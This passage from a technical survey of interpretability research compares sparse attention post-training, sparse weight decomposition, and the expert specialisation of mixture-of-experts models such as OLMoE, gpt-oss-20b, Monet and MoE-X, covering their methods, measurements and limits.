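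### Gates on attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the dense model itself, training it further so that its attention heads move information between far fewer pairs of tokens. They call each connection between two token positions an edge, a term that refers to a weight in the weight-sparse work. The edges in use differ from one text to the next.

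Ordinary attention can't remove a link completely. Its proportions are never exactly zero, so a little information flows from every earlier token. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link that is either open (1) or closed (0). For a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, the gate $A_{ij}$ opens with probability

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is here a smooth S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A match of 4 opens the gate 98 per cent of the time, and a match of −4 opens it 2 per cent of the time. The head then multiplies each attention proportion by its gate. If the proportions for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the gate for 0.7 is open, the head passes on 0.7 times that token's value and nothing from the other two.

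If all the gates are closed, the head passes on nothing. An ordinary head can't do this because its attention proportions must sum to one. In GPT-2, the later layers direct much of their attention to the first token, but after the sparse training this falls to about zero from layer 5 onward.

The gates use the queries and keys that the model already has, so its trained weights can be loaded unchanged. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while capping the next-token loss:

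$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_l|$ for the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE for the next-token loss and $\tau$ for the highest loss allowed. In practice, the procedure turns the cap into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\left[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|+\lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\right]$$

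$\lambda$ falls when the loss is below the cap, shifting training toward closing gates, and rises when the loss is above it, shifting training toward prediction. In one run the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

Some tokens need several links and many need none, so a penalty is used instead of the simpler approach of keeping a fixed number of links per token. The penalty also closes gates gradually, whereas imposing a fixed limit on a finished model breaks it immediately.

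| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss $\tau$ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A 0.04 increase in loss means the probability of the correct token is typically about 4 per cent lower. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. With 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible links to the current and earlier tokens. If the percentage refers to these links, an average GPT-2 head keeps fewer than five.

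OLMo-7B is far larger than the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained for interpretability, and making its attention sparse took only two weeks on one GPU. However, the sequences were very short, even compared with the original OLMo's limit of 2,048 tokens. Draye and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. It kept about 0.4 per cent of its edges and scored 0.919 and 0.922 in two tests of finding a fact in a long text, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a dense version. They describe this result as preliminary and did not study the model's circuits. Finding one fact may also need fewer edges than combining information from many places.

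### Fewer heads in each circuit

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads and edges by their effect on the model's preference for the right answer. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked components they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of that preference.

On one task, copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. In most of those 9 heads, each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance, which is a pattern that a person can recognise. In four comparisons on other tasks, such as indirect object identification and completing the documentation of a Python function, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

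The reduction in edges comes partly from the training, which had already removed more than 99 per cent of them. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, since the training objective has no term for the number of heads. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The earlier doubts about whether small circuits are faithful also apply here.

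An attention edge shows that information moved from one token to another, but not what the information was. To study this in GPT-2, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLP layers with more readable components. They traced how the word "large" leads the model to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of the effect, all reading from the position of "large" and writing to the last position. In the dense model, the same share took more than forty heads. Sparse attention also cut the computing time for each trace from hours to minutes, because closed gates need no analysis.

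Training the transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute, so only the attention part of its circuits became clearer. OLMo's weights are still dense, and a single weight in a dense model usually explains very little. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, none of the weights sampled from the pretrained dense model had a large effect on the loss, but a sizeable group in the sparse models did.

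### Writing a dense matrix as two sparse ones

Yan and colleagues make the weights themselves sparse after training. Their Sparse Weight Decomposition, published in August 2026, approximates a trained weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit. The unit takes a weighted sum of some input channels, using the weights in its column, and writes the result to some output channels, scaled by the weights in its row. A unit that reads ten channels and writes to ten has 20 nonzero weights but contributes to 100 entries of $W$, which is why two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one.

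The procedure chooses $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the matrix's outputs with at most $K$ nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K$$

The activations $h$ come from running the original model on sample text, so errors count most in the directions the model uses most. Finding the best solution is intractable, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from model compression that alternates between the two matrices, improving one while holding the other fixed. A variant needs no text and fits $AB$ directly to $W$. With $K$ set to a quarter of the number of entries in $W$, this variant had a lower relative error in the weights than the version fitted to activations (0.366 versus 0.415), but it raised the loss more.

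Replacing a single matrix takes little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2, with $K$ set to half the original number of entries, 16,384 tokens of text were enough to keep the increase in loss below 0.001. Ordinary transcoders needed about 2 million tokens for a similar result. Yan and colleagues also replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B using 2,048 tokens. Replacing one matrix is a much easier test than replacing the whole model, because the rest of the network is unchanged.

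The resulting circuits have fewer edges than those of the other methods, but they are still large. In one task, the model must complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. With $K$ at a quarter of the entries, and zero ablation, a circuit within that one GPT-2 matrix needed 12,303 edges to keep the full task score, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. After the decomposition, the matrix has 768 units and about 590,000 nonzero entries, or about 768 edges per unit, so the circuit has only about 16 units. But each unit has far more connections than a person can easily read. For comparison, the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues has nine edges in total.

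Some of the units have recognisable themes. Yan and colleagues examined six units from three layers that ranked highly for the year task, and had a language model label each one based on the passages that activated it most. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, one concerned punctuation, and one concerned species names. These labels describe only when a unit is active, and six units are too few to reveal much about the thousands of others.

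### Replacing every matrix at once

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. Errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries further while keeping the zeros in place, lowering the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition and further training used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2.88 billion used to train the comparison model, not counting GPT-2's original training data.

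The comparison model was much less sparse than the models in which people have drawn circuits by hand. About 32 per cent of its weights were nonzero, so a neuron with 768 possible inputs was connected to roughly 240 of them. Matching its loss shows that decomposition is an efficient way to reach moderate sparsity, but not that the method could reach 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, where a neuron has few enough connections to follow.

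The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the decomposed model's circuits reduced performance, while ablating the comparison model's circuits did little harm. This difference may arise partly because Yan and colleagues considered only MLP neurons in the comparison model, and one of those two tasks, indirect object identification, depends heavily on attention.

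### What each method leaves unexplained

| Method | What becomes sparse | What remains hard to read | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | The weights of a separate model | The dense model's computation inside each block | Four-layer model |
| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | The information that tokens exchange, and all the weights | 7 billion parameters |
| Sparse decomposition | The two factors of each weight matrix | Units with hundreds of edges, and their joint effects | All the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2, or one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters |

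The methods also differ in which model they explain. Bridges leave the dense model unchanged, so findings about the sparse counterpart apply to it only as far as the translation is accurate. Sparse attention produces a new model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in GPT-2 before and after the training, only 40 to 50 per cent were the same. For single edges, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent between heads paired at random. Their aim is a model that works in a simpler way, so they don't regard this as a failure. Such a model is enough for a developer who uses it in place of the old one, but its circuits are weak evidence of how the original model works.

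Sparse decomposition stays close to the original when it replaces one matrix. Decomposing a whole model requires further training, which optimises next-token loss rather than agreement with GPT-2's internal steps. Yan and colleagues also warn that the units can change with the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. An analyst would therefore want to see a unit recur across several decompositions before treating it as part of the model's mechanism.

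Units can also affect one another. In one GPT-2 layer, Yan and colleagues compared the effect of removing two units together with the effects of removing each alone. Units after the MLP's nonlinear function contributed almost independently, but for units before it, the joint effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects. This is because whether one unit's contribution passes through the function can depend on what another adds to the same neuron. Of 8,128 pairs of influential units, about a quarter had an interaction at least a tenth as large as their typical individual effects, so an explanation of either unit on its own would be incomplete.

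All three methods train or fit by minimising a loss averaged over sampled text, and this average gives little information about rare inputs. Yan and colleagues therefore advise against treating their decomposition as a certificate of safety, since it may miss rare cases that matter for safety.

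## What experts specialise in when a mixture-of-experts model is trained normally

The methods described so far change a model so that people can analyse it. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are already divided into parts, called experts, to save compute. If each expert had one job that a person could name, researchers would have modular models at the largest scale with no loss of capability. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this, so researchers have to examine what the experts end up doing.

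### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE transformer keeps its attention heads but replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts. A router scores them for each token. It multiplies the token's residual stream $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$, which has one row per expert, and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, as attention does:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{(W_r x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{(W_r x)_j}}$$

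The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the largest proportions, the set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The proportions are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts don't run. Every layer has its own router and experts, and the chosen experts can change with every token.

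Unlike in a weight-sparse model, the weights inside an expert are dense, so the only boundaries that the design adds are those between experts.

These boundaries don't make the model less competitive. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model with 64 experts per layer, of which 8 run on each token, so 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active at a time. The paper reports that MoE models train about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters. The main drawback is that memory has to hold all the experts.

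Developers use the design for their largest models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced three small dense models and one large MoE model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion, or about 6 per cent, are active at a time. The next version, described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5 per cent, are active.

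### Load balancing

Left to itself, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. These improve and attract still more tokens, while the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form:

$$\alpha N\sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert $e$, $P_e$ is the average proportion that the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts, one of which runs on each token, the penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is $2(0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5)=1$ for an even split. It rises to $2(1\times0.9+0\times0.1)=1.8$ if every token goes to the first expert and the router gives that expert an average proportion of 0.9.

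This penalty works against experts that each cover one topic. If a batch contained only medical text, a medical expert would take nearly every token, and the loss would rise. To lower it, the router would have to spread the tokens over all the experts and sort them by something other than topic.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They write the router's input for token $i$ as

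$$h_i=\mu+\xi_i$$

where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what distinguishes this one. If $\mu$ raises the scores of some experts more than others, those experts receive too many tokens. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified balancing loss, that a nearly optimal router lets $\mu$ add about the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount everywhere changes neither the ranking nor the proportions, so the shared part no longer affects the choice. If the tokens share a topic, the router ignores the topic.

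Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Qiu and colleagues earlier found that models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic. They also looked for the effect in finished models. The router suppressed the direction that tokens shared in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, but not in two models balanced by other means. The models also differ in other ways, including the optimiser, so the balancing method may not be the cause.

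The argument weakens as batches grow, since a large batch covers many topics. OLMoE's batches contain about 4 million tokens, so an expert specialising in medicine could receive its fair share of the tokens in each batch. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

### Early measurements on OLMoE

In September 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues defined four measures of expert behaviour and applied them to their own model.

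| Measure | What it counts | Result in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Router saturation | Share of expert choices that already match those of the finished model | Up to about 60% after 1% of pretraining and 80% after 40% (chance: 12.5%) |
| Co-activation | How often two experts run on the same token | High for only a few pairs |
| Domain specialisation | Share of a source's tokens that go to an expert | Nearly 100% for scientific papers from arXiv in one expert, near chance for general web text |
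| Vocabulary specialisation | Share of a token's occurrences that go to an expert | Higher in later layers, up to about 90% for one expert in layer 7 |

Many experts in layer 7 seemed to have themes. One received place names such as "Iran" and "Lebanon", another family words such as "brother" and "daughter", and a third religious words. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read.

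Mixtral, an earlier MoE model from Mistral AI, showed almost no specialisation by domain. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this is because its developers started from a trained dense model, so all its experts began as copies of the same MLP.

The domain measure can easily mislead because it gives the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, not the share of the expert's tokens that come from the domain. Papers from arXiv make up about 0.5 per cent of OLMoE's training data, while an average expert receives 12.5 per cent of all tokens. If an expert with an average load received every arXiv token, those tokens would make up only about 4 per cent of its input, so calling it the arXiv expert would leave out most of what it processes.

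### One domain or many unrelated ones

In October 2026, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, examined what makes up the rest of an expert's work. They start from a counting problem. Text contains many more fine-grained kinds of material, which they call micro-domains, than the 8 to 128 experts in a typical layer. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, for example, are three micro-domains of medicine. Each expert must therefore handle several micro-domains, and there are two views of how training groups them:

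- The Domain Specialisation Hypothesis holds that an expert receives similar micro-domains, so that a phrase such as "medical text" describes it.
- The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis holds that an expert receives a collection of unrelated micro-domains, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated concepts.

Besides load balancing, Lasy and colleagues give another reason to expect one expert to handle unrelated micro-domains. Two concepts that share a neuron interfere only when both are present, and the same may be true of two micro-domains that share an expert. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, whereas programming commands and spices rarely do, so an expert could handle the second pair with less interference.

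They tested this on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and runs 4. Sparse autoencoders supplied the concepts, here called features. To find the features that lead the router to an expert, Lasy and colleagues used the margin

$$m_i(x)=h_i(x)-\tau_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the score it must beat to be among the top $k$. If the expert scores 1.8 and has to beat 1.5, its margin is 0.3. A feature that contributes 0.5 to the margin is then decisive, because the router would pass over the expert without it. Lasy and colleagues estimated these contributions from gradients and kept the 20 features that most specifically supported each expert.

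A language model described every feature in words, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If each expert had a single domain, its features should fall into one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6.

One group per expert is a strict standard, since a broad domain could span several groups. But if 50 groups were divided evenly among 32 experts without overlap, each expert would have only one or two, so the result is strong evidence against experts specialising in single domains. It also shows that the mixture isn't random.

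In a second test, which needed no autoencoder, Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, such as legal texts, computer code and medical papers. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the tokens sent to that expert by that source's share of all tokens. A few experts had ratios well above 1 for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

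Neither test rules out that an expert performs the same operation on many kinds of text. For instance, an expert that closes brackets would receive brackets from law, chemistry and code, and its features might be spread across many groups. Lasy and colleagues do not settle whether experts receive tokens that are alike or tokens that need the same processing.

### Superposition inside an expert

An expert that receives unrelated kinds of text could still represent them separately. Chaudhari and colleagues studied this by training toy networks, like those of Elhage and colleagues, to compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and then recover them. A dense network could use all 20 dimensions for every input, while the MoE networks divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

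The dense network stored the most concepts per dimension. As the number of experts increased, this ratio fell toward one, at which point superposition is no longer necessary. Two concepts in different experts can't interfere if only one of those experts runs, so each concept has fewer others that can interfere with it.

The MoE models had less superposition than the dense network but a higher error in every condition, though the gap in error narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract, however, suggests that MoE models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". In another experiment, 461 of the 1,000 experts across 100 networks represented no concept free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a way to remove superposition completely, but it needs an expert for every combination of concepts that can occur together, which is about 17 trillion experts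 if ten of 100 concepts occur at once.

These networks have no attention and learn from artificial data. Chaudhari and colleagues also call a concept monosemantic if it doesn't overlap with others, even if it is spread over several neurons. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a person could interpret the neurons one at a time.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied individual neurons in 12 language models, some dense and some MoE. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found), and equals 1 when both are perfect.

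A single neuron was often almost as good as 64 in the MoE models, but usually much worse than 64 in the dense models. The MoE advantage was smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, than in a Qwen3 model that runs about 6 per cent. OLMoE also beat a dense model with about as many total parameters, so having more parameters can't be the whole explanation.

However, two features of the method favour MoE models. First, Herbst and colleagues searched every layer and every expert for the best neuron for each concept, which shows that some neurons are clean but doesn't measure how clean a typical neuron is. Second, they tested an expert's neurons only on tokens the router had sent to that expert. They acknowledge that the router had therefore already done part of the sorting. If 90 out of 100 such tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1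 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Unless the samples are rebalanced after routing, some of the high scores may come from the router.

An expert can have cleaner neurons even when the router sends it a mix of concepts. Lasy and colleagues argue that one may even encourage the other. Concepts compete only with others in the same expert, so grouping concepts that rarely occur together reduces competition.

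### Describing a whole expert in words

The two groups disagree more directly about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues took hundreds of experts from three models and found the 20 passages in which each one added most to the residual stream. A language model used these passages to write a one-sentence description of each expert. A second language model then used the description to try to separate ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test.

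Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, rather than covering broad domains or simply detecting particular tokens. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in mathematical formulas, and another links chemical word endings such as "-amine" to what follows.

They checked 30 of the descriptions with new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was either the largest contributor to the expected word or among the eight largest. Being among the eight largest is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts on a token, so an expert can reach the top eight by being selected and not counting against the word.

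Lasy and colleagues tested the same kind of description under stricter conditions. For each expert, they used 15 passages containing tokens it received and 85 without. They compared three methods of describing experts. The simplest lists the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert. The second is Herbst and colleagues' method. The third, RouterInterp, takes 45 features per expert. For each feature, it shows a language model passages in which the router chose the expert and passages in which it didn't. The model then writes one description that covers them all.

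| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Part of the drop from 0.8 comes from the lower share of true cases. A description that catches 80 per cent of the true cases and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the others has an F1 of 0.80 on ten passages of each kind, but 0.55 on 15 true cases and 85 others.

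The rest probably comes from the choice of passages. Herbst and colleagues used passages where an expert had its strongest effect, while Lasy and colleagues used any tokens the expert received. An expert may do something coherent when it contributes most and many other things at other times. On OLMoE, 19 per cent of the descriptions made with the older method were so narrow that they scored zero.

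RouterInterp's descriptions do better because they list several functions. For example, one expert responds to programming commands in C and to spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. But the descriptions are still far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, one version had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. If an expert responds to 15 out of 100 passages, such a description correctly picks about 10 of them and wrongly picks about 11 others. Adding features makes the descriptions longer but improves them less and less.

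A label based on an expert's strongest effects may help a reviewer find the part of a model that closes brackets. But the label may not cover all the expert's uses, so it can't justify removing the expert or assuming that it plays no part in anything else. Herbst and colleagues advise against relying on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

### Sets of experts and routes through the layers

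Since several experts process each token, sets of experts may be easier to interpret than single ones. Wang and colleagues compared the sets that whole texts activated in three MoE models. The texts were solutions by 60 models to 30 mathematics competition problems. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the processing. They then measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. If each set has 20 experts and they share 15, the overlap is 15/25, or 60 per cent.

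When different models solved the same problem, the sets of experts used to process their solutions overlapped by about 60 per cent. The overlap was roughly the same when one model solved different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem twice. The set of experts therefore depends at least as much on which model wrote the text as on the problem it solves.

The set of experts a model uses can also change between reading and writing. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read an exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once it began to answer the question, so looking only at the prompt would have missed the difference.

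Other research finds that much of the routing is the same for every topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains. Wang and colleagues summarise such findings as showing that a small core of experts does most of the processing in every domain, and that only some of the remaining experts are sensitive to the subject.

Wang and colleagues trace these patterns to the router's simplicity. Because it only multiplies its input by a matrix, similar inputs must receive similar scores. But very different inputs can also receive similar scores, as they found in five models. Routing can still carry information about a text, and they cite security research in which expert choices can leak what users asked. However, it is hard to find a meaning in the patterns that a person can understand. Wang and colleagues conclude that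 explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the residual stream, a problem that dense models already pose.

Lasy and colleagues propose studying the exact combination of experts a token uses, or its route through the layers, but tested neither. A combination could be far more specific than a single expert, but there are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, and about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 from 64. The number of possible routes multiplies with every layer. Lasy and colleagues also point to models with many more experts, whose routing may be easier to interpret.

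Another option is to assign experts to human categories from the start. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, tried this in a small network that reconstructs sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With five experts, one per category, the error was 16.6. When the router learned its own division, the lowest error was about 15.7, with seven experts. The learned division followed the categories closely but also cut across them. The human categories therefore did not work best in this network, although the two extra experts may explain part of the difference, and a network for sketches differs greatly from a language model.

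## Mixture-of-experts models designed for readable experts

Ordinary training leaves most experts handling a mixture of unrelated tasks. Several research groups have therefore changed the experts or the router so that each expert, or each neuron inside it, represents one thing. They measure success in very different ways, so it helps to compare their models on how many parts have a tested label, how removing a part affects other abilities, how the model compares with an ordinary one of similar size, and how large the largest trained model is.

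### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 stored parts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, the obvious remedy is to add many more, but storing them takes a lot of memory. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) gives the example of PEER, an earlier design whose experts have one neuron each. With a million experts per layer and 2,048 residual channels, a single PEER layer needs 4.3 billion parameters.

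Monet stores half-experts and combines them. An expert is a small MLP, so it has a matrix of input weights and a matrix of output weights. Each layer stores 512 input matrices $U_i$ and 512 output matrices $V_j$, and every input matrix can pair with every output matrix:

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and the formula leaves out the biases. Each of the 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs counts as an expert. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, an expert has 16 neurons, so each half has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, and the 1,024 halves together have about 34 million. Storing every expert separately would take 17 billion weights per layer, 512 times as many.

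The router scores the input halves and the output halves separately, keeps the best few of each, and weights each expert by the product of its two halves' proportions. It therefore can't select experts independently. If it keeps input halves 1 and 2 and output halves 5 and 6, all four combinations run, so it can't choose only 1 with 5 and 2 with 6.

Monet also doesn't save computation the way an ordinary MoE model does. It calculates all 512 halves of each kind for every token, because skipping them would be inefficient with so many possible experts. The 512 input halves contain 8,192 neurons, the usual number for an MLP of this width.

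Park and colleagues trained dense models with the LLaMA architecture, a common transformer design, on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the better of two Monet versions, the one that splits each expert's neurons into two groups instead of separating input from output weights.

| Parameters, dense / Monet | No examples in the prompt, dense / Monet | Five examples, dense / Monet |
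|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% / 45.3% | 49.2% / 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% / 47.8% | 51.8% / 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% / 51.1% | 56.7% / 55.0% |

Monet performs slightly worse in every comparison, despite having 8 to 10 per cent more parameters. This disadvantage is small compared with the hundredfold increase in compute for weight-sparse models. The gap is widest at the largest model size, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

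### Removing Monet's experts by subject

One of Monet's experts is active on the names of US states. Two others respond to the token "Bay", one in phrases like "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how accurate such descriptions are in general.

Their main test removes many experts at once. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, divided into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high in that domain as in any other. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, groups of four layers share their routing, which gives six groups and about 1.57 million experts to label. The published counts of labelled experts add up to about 32 per cent of that total.

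Deleting a domain's experts lowered the score in that domain by about 2.7 percentage points on average, and in each of the others by about 0.2. The damage was therefore well targeted but far from complete. The model scores about 35 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so a loss of 2.7 points removes roughly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Some of the changes also rest on very few questions, such as engineering's loss of 4.1 points, which amounts to six more wrong answers out of 145.

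The number of experts labelled for a domain is a poor guide to how much of that domain's knowledge they contain. History had the most, 118,407, and deleting them lowered the history score by 2.1 points. Deleting the 30,155 chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points.

When Park and colleagues ran similar tests on other models, the damage spread more widely. In the dense model, however, their rule selected an average of 6 per cent of the neurons for each domain, compared with 2.2 per cent of the experts in Monet. Removing almost three times as large a share is likely to do more harm in other domains, so the comparison overstates Monet's advantage. In OLMoE, no expert met the rule for any domain, so they had to use a looser one.

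The effects were larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a Monet model on code and measured the share of problems that it solved at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points in Python and by an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. When given the opening lines of a Python function, the model without these experts sometimes continued in C or with shell commands. JavaScript was the least affected by the deletion of its own experts, with a drop of 9.1 points.

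They also deleted experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic output. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 93 per cent of the prompts chosen to provoke such output. Deleting 4.1 per cent of the experts lowered this share to 77 per cent and left the benchmark average unchanged. Deleting 14.4 per cent lowered the share to 56 per cent and the benchmark average from 47.8 to 46.7. Deleting experts could therefore make a model less toxic, but could not guarantee that it is unable to produce toxic text.

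### MoE-X: a wide layer with few active neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) aimed for readable neurons instead of readable experts. They began with small models trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. In chess, the position on the board is known exactly, so one can check whether a neuron tracks a fact about it, such as whether a knight is on a given square.

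Their coverage score is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each such fact, averaged over all the facts. A second score, reconstruction, measures how well the neurons' activations reveal the whole board. Coverage was higher in wider MLPs and, up to a point, in models with fewer neurons active at once.

An MoE layer already has both properties. Take $M$ experts with activations $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(M)}$ and router proportions $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_M$. Placing the scaled activations side by side gives

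$$z=[\,\omega_1 z^{(1)},\;\dots,\;\omega_M z^{(M)}\,]$$

Joining the experts' output matrices into one large matrix then gives exactly the same result as the original layer. Eight experts of 2,048 neurons each become a single layer of 16,384 neurons, at least 12,288 of which are zero when two experts run.

MoE-X makes two changes to increase the number of zeros. The experts use ReLU, which in the chess models reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. The router also favours the experts that are likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from each expert's weights. It treats the weights that read a given channel as random draws from a bell curve. A neuron's input sum then also follows a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ that depend on the token,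 and the expected number of active neurons in an expert with $D$ neurons is

$$D\,\Phi(\mu/s)$$

where $\Phi(\mu/s)$ is the probability that the sum is positive. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 gives about 47, so the router would prefer the expert with −2. The estimate orders the experts well, with a correlation stronger than 0.95 in size between the router's scores and the true counts.

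Yang and colleagues compared chess models that use the same number of parameters per token:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard MoE with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement over a dense model comes from using an MoE layer, and most of the rest comes from ReLU. The new router adds about 0.01 to each score. A dense model with a very wide MLP reached a coverage of 0.53 in the preliminary study. Width may therefore matter more than the division into experts, although the settings may not be fully comparable.

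Monet scored below the plain dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's experts can't act independently, as in the example with four combinations above. However, they scored individual neurons in small chess models, while the claim about Monet concerns whole experts in language models.

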